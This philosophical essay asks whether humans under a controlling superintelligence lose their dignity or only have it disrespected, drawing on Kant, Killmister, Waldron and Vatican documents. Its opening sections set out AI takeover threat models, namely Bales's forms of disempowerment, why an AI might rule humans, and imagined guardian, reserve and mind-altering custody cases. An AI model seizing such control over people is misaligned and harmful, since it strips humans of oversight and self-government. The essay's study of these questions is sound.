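# Whether Human Dignity Can Be Lost or Only Disrespected Under Superintelligent Custody

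## Superintelligent custody and the meanings of dignity

Human dignity, in modern ethics and law, is a worth or status that all human beings share equally and that nobody has to earn. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in and whether anyone can lose it. A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would far outperform every human being at essentially every intellectual task. If one took control of the world and kept human beings alive but decided how they lived, those people might lose their dignity, or they might keep all of it while the AI disrespected it. Which description is right depends on what dignity is, and the answer also affects how such a life compares with human extinction.

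The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, raised this worry publicly in October 2025, when it opened its *Statement on Superintelligence* for signatures. The early signatories, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Signatories ask for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The word "dignity" appears in a paragraph of context above the sentence people sign, not in the sentence itself. In that paragraph, the institute lists concerns that range from economic obsolescence, through "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", to national security risks and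 human extinction. The 71,390 signatures on the site in July 2026, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's version of the petition, therefore don't show that the signatories believe people can lose their dignity.

Still, the list goes further than its best-known predecessor, the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* reprints. That statement mentions extinction, which it compares with pandemics and nuclear war, but nothing that might happen to survivors.

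### How an AI could take control and leave people alive

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines "AI takeover" as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He distinguishes three possible meanings of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people, where power is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friendships and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

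People can be disenfranchised and still live well. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources and running a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The people on Earth are disenfranchised because they have no say in most of what happens, but their daily lives may be excellent. Having power over people also doesn't always mean dominating them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides on the players' training and positions with their consent and for their good.

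Bales considers two reasons a powerful AI might govern human beings. Their labour might be useful to it, and free humans might threaten it by trying to shut it down or by building a rival. Both reasons apply only in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where the AI is strong enough to overpower people but still has something to gain or fear from them. Above that zone, the AI has little reason to govern anyone, and what happens next depends on its appetite for resources. If that appetite is unlimited, even human bodies are raw material. Bales also mentions two ways people could survive with a society of their own. The AI might have some minimal concern for human flourishing and autonomy, or people might hold weapons so destructive that seizing the Earth would not be worth the retaliation.

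Bales himself thinks that the case for radical disempowerment rests on speculative claims and that the matter is unsettled. Others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more confident and expect something worse. The institute holds that if anyone builds superintelligence soon with anything like current methods, the most likely outcome is extinction. Rule over living humans therefore looks like a middle outcome between continued human control and extinction, and it would require an AI whose goals involve getting something from people or doing something for them. The likelihood of such rule has little bearing on whether dignity can be lost, but it considerably affects how urgent the question is.

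Superintelligent custody is a convenient name for this middle outcome, in which humans stay alive but an AI far more capable than they are has final control over how they live, and they cannot resist it. People who can deter the AI with weapons are not in custody, because they can still resist. People under a kind AI are in custody if it has this control. Custody can also begin gradually. The essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility of an AI that leaves people free in the areas that matter less to it and only later narrows that freedom.

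### Care that the cared-for cannot understand

History offers many examples of rule by force, but none of rule by a being whose reasons its subjects could never grasp. The computer scientist Conitzer explores this idea in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* through invented memoirs narrated by humans who have come to serve the interests of ants. The humans stand for a superintelligence and the ants for us.

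In one memoir, humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and drop them beside the colonies in order to spear them. Some ants get eaten. The ants don't know why, and they couldn't understand an anteater farm if someone tried to explain it. In another, humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and the ageing of the sun, but they treat the Ant Hill as a sacred concept and will not alter it, so the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. A later narrator works for a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, whose members long ago gave up asking the ants directly. They now interpret what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and they have concluded, after some controversy, that certain ants would like to travel near the speed of light and watch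 other colonies develop at an accelerated pace. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the options would no longer be ants as we know them.

He questions the assumption that current ideas for aligning AI with human wishes would carry over to superintelligence, and dignity is not his subject. The humans in his stories are also nominally servants, but they decide everything of consequence. The stories show that devoted care is compatible with total control, and that a keeper's silence need not express contempt, since there may be nothing it could say that its wards would understand.

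The analogy fails in an important respect because people in custody, unlike ants, might know very well that they are being looked after and might ask for reasons. Conitzer also considers the possibility that superintelligence would only somewhat exceed the best human specialists, in which case people could still weigh in on decisions with effort and help. He sees no good grounds for confidence in this. If it were true, though, an AI that explained nothing would be refusing to explain rather than unable to.

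### Three imagined cases

The three cases that follow are inventions. They are simple on purpose, and none of them is a forecast.

In the guardian case, humans live in comfort. The AI treats them courteously and consults them about its plans, but it makes all the important decisions and nobody can remove it. In Bales's terms, these people are disenfranchised but hardly incapacitated. Whether the AI dominates them is debatable. A defender might compare it to Allen's honourable coach, but the coach's players consented to the arrangement and could presumably leave the team. On a view that Bales takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, the ability to control people can amount to domination even if the ruler never uses it.

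In the reserve case, the AI keeps, feeds and studies a human population. It need not be cruel, and people may still marry, quarrel and bury their dead, but it does not explain itself to them or reply when they address it.

The altered-minds case is different in kind because the AI has changed the people themselves. It has altered living humans, or bred later generations, so that they cannot reason about a life of their own or want one, though they may be perfectly content. Bales notes that shaping people's beliefs and preferences is one way of exercising power, but this AI goes further and removes the capacity to form certain thoughts and wishes.

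Extinction is the fourth outcome and serves as the comparison. After it there is nobody left for the AI to treat well or badly.

### Four meanings of dignity

Four broad meanings of the word stand out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*.

- Bearing, or gravitas: poise and composure, for instance in someone who stays calm under insult.
- Integrity: living up to standards of character and conduct, whether one's own or other people's.
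- Rank: an elevated social position, such as a bishop's or a duke's.
- Human dignity: the unearned worth or status that all human beings share equally.

A person can plainly lose the first three. People lose their composure or their titles, and they betray their principles. Only the fourth is puzzling, and it is surprisingly recent. Until about 1830–1850, neither the English word nor its Latin and French counterparts had any settled use for the worth of all persons. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined dignity as "rank of elevation". The word does not appear in the American Declaration of Independence, and it appears only once in the French Declaration of 1789, in connection with the privileges of public office.

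The change shows up in law over the following century. The 1848 French decree abolishing slavery called it an assault upon human dignity. The word appeared, possibly with its new meaning, in the Mexican constitution of 1917 and the Weimar constitution of 1919. By 1948 the new meaning was normal, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights opened with the "inherent dignity" of "all members of the human family". The preamble to the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights derives the covenant's rights from that inherent dignity.

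Scholars disagree about who deserves the credit. Many philosophers name Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1785 that persons have a worth beyond any price and that we must never treat them merely as means. Mordacci's *A Short History and Theory of Respect* likewise mainly credits the Enlightenment, and Kant above all, with turning a hierarchical idea of respect into an egalitarian one. The historian of philosophy Remy Debes thinks his colleagues have greatly overestimated Kant's influence here. Some scholars go back to Cicero, who wrote of the dignity of the human race. But Cicero used the phrase to argue that a life of sensual pleasure was beneath us, which makes dignity a standard to live up to and gives nobody a claim against anyone else. The philosopher Stephen Darwall prefers the seventeenth-century lawyer Samuel Pufendorf, who observed that the last argument against an arrogant man is usually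 "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself". That argument requires a listener, which the reserve case lacks.

People who accept human dignity in the modern sense still disagree about what it is. Some take it to be an inner worth that a person has whatever others think or do. Others take it to be a high rank that all persons hold equally; the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that it is the old nobility extended to everyone. On Martha Nussbaum's capability account, dignity requires real opportunities, for example to reason, to associate with others and to take part in government. The older meanings survive in the idea of dignity as self-respecting conduct, which people admire in prisoners who refuse to grovel.

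### Two kinds of respect

Dignity calls for respect, but "respect" is ambiguous too. Lingle's *Rethinking Respect* describes the puzzle Darwall began with in 1977. Moralists maintain that everyone is owed respect, yet we also think that people can deserve or fail to deserve it. Both claims can hardly be true of the same attitude.

Darwall's solution was to distinguish two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is a positive assessment of a person or the strengths of their character, as when someone respects a colleague as a philosopher. It varies with merit. Recognition respect is a disposition to give something its proper weight when deciding what to do, and to act accordingly, as when someone respects a neighbour's rights. It doesn't require admiration. A doctor can think a patient's decision foolish and still respect it by not interfering. All persons are equally owed recognition respect.

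A superintelligence would presumably judge human beings to be poor at mathematics, foresight and perhaps morals, and it might be right. But it could not infer from this how much weight it ought to give them in its decisions. The guardian in the first case may fail to give people due weight if it asks for their opinions out of politeness and then decides as though it had never heard them.

Lingle finds Darwall's account incomplete because he does not explain why two such different attitudes both count as respect. She argues that the basic form of respect is an inclination to take another person's perspective because one values it, and that recognition respect for persons is mainly behavioural and derives from this basic form. If she is right, an AI could show the behaviour without having any of the underlying attitude, and it would be unclear whether people in the guardian case were getting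 all they were owed.

### What "losing" dignity could mean

The Future of Life Institute does not define dignity, and its wording varies. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the page is dated later than the event), the press release for the launch, uses "erosion of dignity and human control" instead of "losses".

Human dignity in international law is usually taken to be inalienable and unconditional, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity*, meaning that people have it because they are human and need not do anything to earn or keep it. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, conclude that AI cannot degrade this intrinsic dignity. When people complain that a machine has violated it, the charitable reading is that the machine treated someone as if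 they had none. Rueda and colleagues allow that AI can degrade status dignity, which depends on a person's role or conduct, but they want critics to specify the harm.

The law sometimes treats dignity as a standard that a life can fail to meet, even though the person living it has lost no worth. Article 23 of the Universal Declaration, for example, gives workers a right to pay that ensures "an existence worthy of human dignity". A loss of dignity could mean that whole populations live below that standard. It could also mean that human beings fall in rank, or that an AI remakes them into creatures without whatever gives people dignity now.

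Alternatively, the word "dignity" may add nothing. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin wrote in 2003 that dignity "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy", and Rueda and colleagues complain that in debates about AI it often stands in for more concrete values such as equality and autonomy. The institute's list already includes freedom, civil liberties and control. If dignity is a separate item, something should still be wrong with custody after we have counted the loss of those three. The guardian case is probably the best place to look for it, since so little else is wrong there. Even if we found it, it would be unclear whether the AI had destroyed these people's dignity or had violated it while leaving it in place.

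## The difference between violating dignity and destroying it

People who think nobody can lose human dignity call it inherent, inalienable, inviolable or indestructible, often treating the four words as synonyms. The words have different meanings, and a writer can easily argue that dignity has one of these properties and then conclude that it has another.

### Inherent, inalienable, inviolable, indestructible

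Dignity is inherent if people have it because of what they are, without anyone conferring it on them. It is inalienable if people cannot lose it by renouncing it, selling it or behaving badly. It is inviolable if nobody is permitted to violate it. It is indestructible if nothing can deprive a living person of it.

Whether inherent dignity can be destroyed depends on why one thinks it is inherent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone who traces dignity to the possession of a soul will probably deny that anything can destroy it, whereas someone who traces it to rational agency will probably accept that extreme trauma or a sharp blow to the head can. The philosopher Robert Hanna holds a view of the second kind in *On The Deeper Source of The Fragility of Human Dignity*. He thinks dignity is innate and inalienable, and that people, including neo-Nazis, keep it however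 badly they act. But he also thinks people lose it when something destroys the capacities it rests on, as severe brain damage or the final stages of Alzheimer's disease may do, even if the body lives on.

A status can also be inalienable without being inherent. Until 1963 a British hereditary peer could not renounce the title, although a monarch had created it and Parliament could take it away. Inviolability can exist without any of the other three. Under international law an ambassador is inviolable, which means the host government must not arrest or harm her. But this protection comes from her appointment, she can resign, and the protection lapses after her posting ends.

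Finally, someone could believe that every human being has an indestructible soul and still think that the police may torture a kidnapper to find the child he has hidden. On this view the kidnapper's dignity is indestructible but not inviolable, since a good enough reason can override it. A German court rejected that reasoning in 2004, when it found Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, guilty. Two years earlier he had used the threat of force against a kidnapping suspect, hoping to save an eleven-year-old boy who was already dead. The presiding judge cited the first article of the German constitution, under which human dignity is inviolable.

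### How anyone can violate what is inviolable

Taken literally, the judge's reasoning looks contradictory, because she called dignity inviolable while finding that a man had violated it. The same puzzle arises for slavery and torture:

1. Human dignity is inviolable.
2. Nobody can violate what is inviolable.
3. Slave owners and torturers have violated the dignity of their victims.

These statements cannot all be true. If we keep the second and third, we have to conclude that dignity is not inviolable. If we keep the first two, we have to tell torture victims that nobody violated their dignity.

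The solution is to reject the second statement. In declarations and constitutions, "inviolable" expresses a demand that nobody violate dignity, not a prediction that nobody will. Similarly, a bill that is payable on Friday may well go unpaid. An ambassador remains inviolable when kidnappers seize her, and her inviolability is part of what makes the kidnapping an offence. The German constitution also makes protecting dignity a duty of all state authority, which would be pointless if nobody could attack it.

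Under this solution, the inviolability of dignity does not guarantee its survival. Someone can burn a painting even if burning it is absolutely prohibited. Similarly, an absolute prohibition on violating dignity leaves open whether dignity survives a violation.

Jeremy Waldron defends a similar double use of "dignity". In Tanner Lectures first given in 2009, Waldron (2024) notes that the human rights charters call dignity inherent yet require heroic efforts to establish it for everyone. Jeremy Bentham had mocked defenders of natural rights on much the same grounds, for claiming that men are born free and then complaining that so many were born into slavery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bentham called Rousseau's version, that man is born free but is everywhere in chains, "miserable nonsense".

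Waldron thinks it is easy to explain how "dignity" can stand both for a rank that people have and for the demand that others recognise it. In a slave society, a man might be legally free but still be held as a slave, because someone enslaved him by mistake or because his owner kept him after his emancipation. We can call him free without contradiction, and his legal freedom is why others ought to release him. Waldron suggests that every human being might likewise have the status of a free person, even where that freedom so far exists only as a demand on others.

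Waldron's reply shows that Rousseau's claim is consistent, but not that it is true. It also leaves room for real loss. If a kidnapper chained a freed man in a slave society, the man would remain free in law, and the kidnapper would be violating his freedom. But if the legislature repealed his emancipation, he would be a slave in law as well. Anyone who says that people in superintelligent custody resemble the kidnapped man has to name something that preserves their dignity as the law preserved his legal freedom, and that the AI cannot repeal.

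The way people talk about poverty raises a related puzzle. Nelson Mandela once spoke of the poor crying out for food, for shelter and for the dignity of the individual, as if the rich could provide all three. But if dignity is inherent, the poor already have it and nobody can give it to them. Part of the answer is that Mandela was asking for recognition of their dignity, though food and shelter do more for people than recognise them.

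The philosopher Pablo Gilabert distinguishes status-dignity from condition-dignity. Status-dignity consists in the shared human capacities that entitle people to respect, and condition-dignity is the extent to which they can exercise those capacities. The rich can greatly improve a hungry person's condition-dignity, but they cannot give anyone status-dignity.

The philosopher Suzy Killmister, in *Dignity: personal, social, human* (2017), doubts that Gilabert's proposal picks out the right harms. If it were right, she objects, "dignified imprisonment" should be an oxymoron, because prison prevents people from exercising their capacities. She thinks this harm is very different from that of leaving a patient naked on a hospital trolley, which people would usually call undignified. The drafters of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights seem to have thought that imprisonment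 could be dignified, since Article 10 requires that people deprived of their liberty be treated with respect for their inherent dignity. If so, confinement by itself might not injure the dignity of people in custody, and how the AI treats them would matter more. But the comparison with prison makes the AI's custody look better than it is, because a lawful prisoner can usually appeal to a court that has authority over the jailer, while people in the guardian case have no such court.

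### Killmister's three injuries

Part of the trouble is that "violate" is ambiguous. Killmister notes in the 2017 paper that violating something can mean harming it, but we also speak of violating a rule. She therefore avoids the word there, using "affront" when someone fails to treat a person as their dignity requires but leaves that dignity undamaged, and "damage" when the dignity itself suffers.

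Killmister's later book, *Contours of Dignity* (2020), replaces this pair with three injuries. It rejects the dominant view that dignity is an inherent feature of human beings and ties it to the norms people apply to themselves and one another. Rozeboom (2021) sets out the scheme in a review also titled *Contours of Dignity*. People have personal dignity if they hold themselves to norms they would find debasing to break, and social dignity if their community holds them to such norms. They have status dignity if they belong to a social category, such as judges, whose members are due a certain respect. On Killmister's view, human dignity is a status dignity that human practices confer.

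To violate someone's dignity is to break the norms that go with it, or to get the person to break them. A district attorney who refuses to stand when a judge enters the courtroom violates her status dignity, but she is still a judge. Forcing a woman to appear bareheaded in public when she considers this shameful violates her personal dignity.

Frustration means preventing someone from meeting the norms. An old man in a care home may have firm ideas about how he should dress but need help to dress that way, and not get it from the staff. This is painful because he still holds the standard.

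Destroying someone's dignity means removing whatever makes the norms apply to them, so that the norms no longer bind or protect them. Dismissing the judge from the bench would destroy her dignity as a judge. Torture or repeated trauma might destroy personal dignity by leaving the victim without any standards of his own.

One act can inflict more than one of these injuries, and an injury to dignity isn't always a wrong. Rozeboom describes Killmister's example of Barry, a misogynist whose sense of dignity depends on getting attention and affection from any woman he approaches. Women who turn Barry down violate and frustrate his personal dignity, but they don't wrong him, because nobody could justify his demand to them. Custody might produce similar cases. If a man's self-respect depended on humans ruling the planet, the guardian AI would injure his dignity simply by being in charge, but showing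 that it had wronged him would take a further argument.

### Whether a theory must make dignity fragile

Killmister thinks any satisfactory theory must explain how people can come to have less dignity, or none. Her main evidence is testimony. She quotes a Mr. al-Rawi, who was tortured in Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq and said afterwards, "I feel I lost my dignity". He could not raise his head in his own house, and he broke off his engagement because he felt he could not get his dignity back.

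On the dominant view, dignity is an invariable feature of persons. A defender of that view can say the torturers affronted al-Rawi's dignity, but must add that he was mistaken in thinking he had lost it. Killmister finds this inadequate because torture changes something about its victims, and they find it helpful to describe the change as damage to their dignity. She argues that we have some reason to take them at their word until somebody finds another name for what changes. But she allows that a theory might explain such statements away, so the testimony doesn't settle the matter by itself.

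Rozeboom objects to requiring that every theory of dignity make it fragile. He accepts that people can violate dignity, but points out that it can remain intact when they do. Even on Killmister's theory, the judge in the example keeps her status when the attorney stays seated. Rozeboom also thinks that dignity matters so much in modern moral thought partly because some forms of it seem able to withstand whatever others do. We appeal to a person's dignity when everything else that protected them has failed. A good theory should therefore allow for both durable and fragile forms of dignity, even if we find no durable ones.

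Rozeboom sketches how Killmister could do this without returning to the idea of inherent worth. There might be norms of respect that we necessarily apply to ourselves just because we are creatures to whom norms of respect apply. The only way to destroy the dignity that came with those norms would be to destroy the person's agency. He doesn't claim that such norms exist, only that Killmister's theory allows for them.

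I think of the objection as sound, and al-Rawi's words are compatible with it.

 

On Killmister's classification, the torture victim describes losing personal dignity and perhaps social dignity, since he was ashamed before himself and his family. He remained a member of the human community, so even on her account he was still owed the respect that goes with being human. His complaint against the guards arguably depends on this, because if the first torture session had destroyed his human dignity, later sessions could not have violated it. His testimony shows that people can lose something they value enough to call dignity, but it doesn't settle whether they can lose the worth or status that all human beings are said to share.

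### Which injury custody would inflict

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the lawyer Oscar Schachter observed in 1983 that people generally assume they can recognise a violation of dignity even if they cannot define the term. This intuition may be enough for Abu Ghraib, but it is little help with the guardian case, where nobody suffers obvious abuse.

If respect requires that people's decisions about their own lives sometimes bind others, the guardian violates their dignity every day, however politely, but it does not if courtesy and consultation are enough. A theory must also distinguish violations of dignity from minor slights. The philosopher Adam Etinson argues that not every harm to a person is a harm to human dignity, and a slap affronts someone's status without necessarily violating their human dignity. Someone who thinks the guardian's polite disregard is worse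 than a slap has to explain why.

Whether dignity is frustrated depends on whose standards count. People who remember governing themselves might find it shameful to live as dependants, and the guardian would then frustrate their personal dignity for as long as they lived. Their grandchildren might never acquire that standard and so feel no frustration. It would be odd to conclude that the injury had healed. But the guardian would have destroyed the grandchildren's human dignity only if people's control over their common future is part of what gives them dignity.

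The reserve case, where the AI never answers people, is most naturally described as a violation, but it matters what the AI understands. Killmister contrasts the district attorney with a child who stays seated because she doesn't know she should stand, and considers the child's affront to the judge less serious. An AI with no grasp of human dignity would resemble the child, while one that understood it perfectly and ignored it would resemble the attorney. People in the reserve could still hold one another to standards, for example by burying their dead decently. The AI's silence could destroy their dignity only if that dignity depended on the AI's recognition.

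The altered-minds case removes frustration almost entirely, because the altered people may have no standards left to fall short of. But their contentment doesn't prove they are unharmed. Killmister imagines Nora, a woman with a severe cognitive disability who feels no shame whatever she does. A group of young men cajole her into stripping, photograph her and share the pictures. They cannot damage her personal dignity, because she has no standards of her own, but they damage her social dignity, because her community's norms apply to her. Nora lives among people who hold those norms, though, and if the AI altered everyone, there might be nobody left to hold them.

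If dignity rests on rational agency, the AI destroyed the dignity of any living people whose agency it removed. But the later generations it bred without that capacity never had any dignity to violate, frustrate or destroy, so anyone who claims that breeding them this way was an injury must identify who suffered it.

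## Dignity as an inner worth that no ruler can remove

If people in superintelligent custody resemble the freed man whom a kidnapper chained, something must preserve their dignity as the law preserved his freedom. The traditional answer is that each of them has an inner worth. *Dignity and Rights* (Zylberman, 2025) explains that this usually means dignity is a value that people have by nature, that serves no further purpose, and that a person would still have if nobody else existed. Kantians often trace this worth to our rational nature, and Catholics often trace it to our creation in the image of God. On this view, a ruler who treats people badly doesn't change their dignity, just as he doesn't change their blood groups.

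### Price and dignity

The best-known version comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Most things, he argues, have worth only because somebody needs or wants them. Bread, for instance, would be worthless if nobody got hungry. But a categorical imperative, a moral command that binds every rational being whatever it wants, could exist only if something had absolute worth, which doesn't depend on anyone's needs or wants. Kant claims that rational nature has this worth. He concludes that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means.

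Kant then imagines a community of rational beings who live under laws they give themselves, which he calls the realm of ends. Everything in it has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent could replace it, and a dignity if it is "elevated above all price, and admits of no equivalent." Skill and hard work have a market price. Wit and a lively imagination have what he calls an affective price, because we enjoy them without needing them. Keeping promises and being kind on principle have an inner worth, and neither nature nor art can supply a substitute for them. Kant attributes dignity to morality, and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality.

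A superintelligence could supply substitutes for almost everything that Kant says has a price. It could do people's jobs and might well be funnier than they are, so nobody would have much reason to pay for what they can do. But this would not reduce their dignity. Kant holds that the worth of good principles lies in the disposition to act on them, even when the action fails. A woman in custody who means to keep her word to a neighbour therefore has as much inner worth as she would if she were free, however little she can accomplish.

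Kant also considers how an all-powerful ruler would have to judge us. He writes that "the essence of things does not alter through their external relations", and that anyone, even the highest being, must judge a person by what alone constitutes that person's absolute worth. He has God in mind, but the same should hold for a lesser ruler. Being in an AI's power is an external relation, so it gives the AI no grounds for thinking less of people.

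Kant also writes in this passage that the supreme ruler judges people's worth by their selfless conduct. That suggests that good people have more worth than bad ones, and that people could lose it through their own behaviour, if not through anything a ruler did. Coghlan, in *The Moral Depth of Human Dignity*, describes how Kantians might answer this difficulty. "Moral rogues" have less of the dignity that comes from fulfilling one's duties, but as much as anybody of the dignity that comes from being capable of moral action. Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* supports this answer, because it holds that we owe respect even to the vicious. On this view, an AI that behaved better than its wards could not use their failings as an excuse to disrespect them.

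### The dignity a criminal can lose

Kant did think a court could take away one kind of dignity. In the *Science of Right*, the part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* on law, he writes that everyone in a state has at least the dignity of a citizen, except someone who has lost it through his own crime. The state may keep such a criminal alive as the mere instrument of someone else's will, and a court may even make him another citizen's property. His owner may then sell him and use his powers for any purpose that isn't shameful, but may not kill or maim him.

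Kant holds that a criminal can lose his civil personality but keeps his inborn personality, so others may not treat him merely as a means to their purposes. He gives the example of a proposal to spare a condemned man if he agrees to dangerous medical experiments and survives them. He thinks a court would reject this with scorn, even though doctors might learn something useful, because justice that is traded for something else is no longer justice.

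Custody would strip whole populations of their civil dignity, which would be wrong under Kant's rules. He allows only a court to impose this loss, and only on someone guilty of a crime. Nobody can make himself a slave by contract, because he would cease to be a person, and only a person can make a contract. If custody is a form of slavery, even people who had voted to hand themselves over to the AI would not be bound by that vote. Children do not inherit slavery either, so the AI would wrong people born in custody as much as it had wronged their grandparents.

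The guardian in particular resembles what Kant calls paternal government, which treats citizens as children and which he considers the most despotic government of all. He contrasts it with patriotic government, under which the state may treat its subjects like members of a family but must follow laws that recognise their independence. Nobody in the guardian's care is independent of its will, even if its courtesy might pass for family feeling.

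Inner worth is less comforting than it sounds. Kant's enslaved criminal still has it, but it secures him little beyond his life, his limbs and protection from shameful uses. The *Science of Right* also denies subjects any right to rebel. They may complain if the ruler breaks the law, but they must endure even abuses that seem unbearable. Kant might have exempted people in custody from this duty, because he was writing about a state that represents the united will of its people, and the guardian does not represent that will. Still, he evidently thought that someone could have a worth beyond price and live in almost total subjection.

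### Whether Kant meant an inner value

The philosopher Oliver Sensen thinks most readers have misunderstood Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sensen argues that Kant does not base the duty to respect people on any absolute inner value they have, or use "dignity" to mean such a value.

Both sides can cite the *Groundwork*. Kant explicitly equates dignity with inner worth, but he also writes that nothing has any worth except what the law determines for it, which seems to make worth depend on the moral law. If so, we owe people respect because the law commands it, not because we have noticed something precious in them, and their worth follows from that command. Kant also describes dignity as a prerogative that rational beings have over mere beings of nature, which sounds more like a rank than a value.

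Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, likewise argues that humanity has a status, and thinks speaking of its value is misleading. Kant requires us to act only on maxims (the rules on which we act) that we could will everyone to follow. Bader holds that having humanity includes someone in that "everyone".

Whether dignity is a status or a value matters in the guardian case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a status demands respect, along with rights and duties, whereas a value may call for fostering or enhancement. The guardian fosters human beings admirably, so if dignity were only a value, there would be little reason to fault it.

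Sensen's reading changes the case for a dignity that survives custody but doesn't defeat it. A command to respect people holds even if no one obeys it, just as an inner value would remain even if no one noticed it. On Bader's account, an AI that left human beings out when testing its maxims would be testing them wrongly, because people would still belong to the group it had ignored.

The two readings have different implications if the AI is not a rational agent. Kant thinks that moral commands apply only to rational beings, so if the AI is just a very powerful mechanism, they don't bind it, and it can no more disrespect people than an avalanche can. Someone who believes in inner value could still say that something of absolute worth is under bad control. On Sensen's reading, it is harder to see what the complaint would be, except against the people who built the machine.

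### The Catholic version

Catholic teaching is more explicit than Kant about what people can and cannot lose. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a Vatican declaration approved by Pope Francis, distinguishes four senses of "dignity". Ontological dignity belongs to people simply because they exist and God has willed, created and loved them, and nothing can annul it. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, and those who do great evil can lose it. Social dignity concerns living conditions. When we call extreme poverty undignified, we are judging the poor person's situation, not the person. Existential dignity concerns how people experience their lives. Someone who seems to lack nothing essential may still struggle to live with peace, joy and hope.

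That last description fits the guardian case, where living conditions are excellent but people may find their lives pointless. In the reserve case, social dignity depends on how well the AI looks after people. Ontological dignity is the same in both cases. The Vatican also quotes John Paul II, who said in 1979 that people's dignity is infringed when they cannot exercise their right of participation. By that standard, the guardian infringes people's dignity however comfortable it makes them.

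Krouglov (2024), in *The Kantian Concept of Human Dignity Today*, describes a very different idea of dignity in post-Soviet Russia. Krouglov argues that ordinary Russians increasingly reduce dignity to access to material benefits, and that the 1993 constitution has turned it into a "right" to comfortable living conditions. The guardian could fully satisfy that right.

The Vatican also argues that dignity cannot be something other people grant to a person because of his or her gifts or qualities. If they granted it, they could withdraw it, so it would be conditional and alienable. That consequence doesn't prove that dignity isn't such a grant. The Vatican's conclusion depends on the religious premise that God bestows dignity and never revokes it. The AI cannot revoke it either, since it never granted it. The Vatican maintains that reason alone can recognise human dignity, but readers without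 the faith will want to know what, other than God, could be its source.

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's January note on artificial and human intelligence, treats intelligence as an essential aspect of how God created humans in his image. A more intelligent machine might therefore seem to threaten human dignity. One answer is that no such machine exists. In *AI*, published in the Vatican's newspaper, Tornielli (2025) explains that, according to the note, AI is a tool that performs tasks but cannot think. *Dignitas Infinita* gives the stronger answer that the image of God refers to the dignity of man and woman, not to their intellectual abilities. This answer would hold even if a machine could think.

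Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) reprints a paragraph of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's note on AI, that warns against ascribing "undue worth" to AI. The paragraph quotes a verse from the Book of Wisdom, according to which a man who makes an idol is better than the idol, because he has life and it never has. People in custody would then be living under something with less worth than themselves. If it cannot think, it also cannot literally disrespect them, so the blame would fall on whoever built it or let it take control. *Antiqua et Nova* also asks us to judge each application of AI by whether its use promotes human dignity. This test assumes that somebody is using the AI, which would not be true under superintelligent custody.

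### The argument from inner worth

Kant, as most people read him, and the Vatican disagree about where human worth comes from, but both could accept this argument:

1. Human dignity is an inner worth, which depends only on what a person is.
2. Custody changes how people live and how the AI treats them, but not what they are.
3. Therefore custody leaves their dignity intact.

Both premises must be about what a person is in the strict sense, meaning the features people have in themselves, apart from their relations to others. In a looser sense, what a person is includes those relations. A woman can become a widow because her husband dies on another continent, and being a widow is then part of what she is. Custody turns people into wards in the same loose sense, which would make the second premise false.

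Understood this way, the second premise is plausible in the guardian and reserve cases, where the AI controls people's lives but leaves their bodies and minds alone. It fails in the altered-minds case, where the AI changes the people themselves. Losing a skill through lack of practice is different from losing the capacity to learn it, so the premise could still hold in the guardian case even if generations of dependence left people unable to make decisions.

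The first premise is more contentious, and Thomas Hobbes rejected it in 1651. He defined dignity, in a passage Zylberman quotes, as a man's public worth, "the value set on him by the commonwealth". A man's worth in general, Hobbes thought, was his price, or what others would give for the use of his power. On this view, if a superintelligence took over the commonwealth, people would have only as much dignity as it chose to give them, and if it had no use for their power, they would have no worth. Stephen Darwall objects that a price creates no duty of respect. For example, a toaster has a price, but its owner may throw it out when it breaks.

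The political theorist Colin Bird defends a view related to Hobbes's but more humane, in which people acquire dignity when others actually respect them. He compares inner worth to the medieval idea of a just price, which supposedly lay in the goods themselves, regardless of what anyone would pay for them. Bird thinks philosophers should give up the idea of inner worth, as economists gave up the just price.

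Zylberman replies to Bird that the fact that people respect someone does not explain why they should. Some hotels once turned away Jewish guests, but that does not show that they ought to have. If dignity is only a social fact, Bird cannot explain why anyone has a duty to respect others. But if he appeals to the real worth of human beings, he is relying on inner worth after all. He seems to do this when he remarks that contempt does not change a person's value, just as bankruptcy does not prove that a restaurant's food had no merit.

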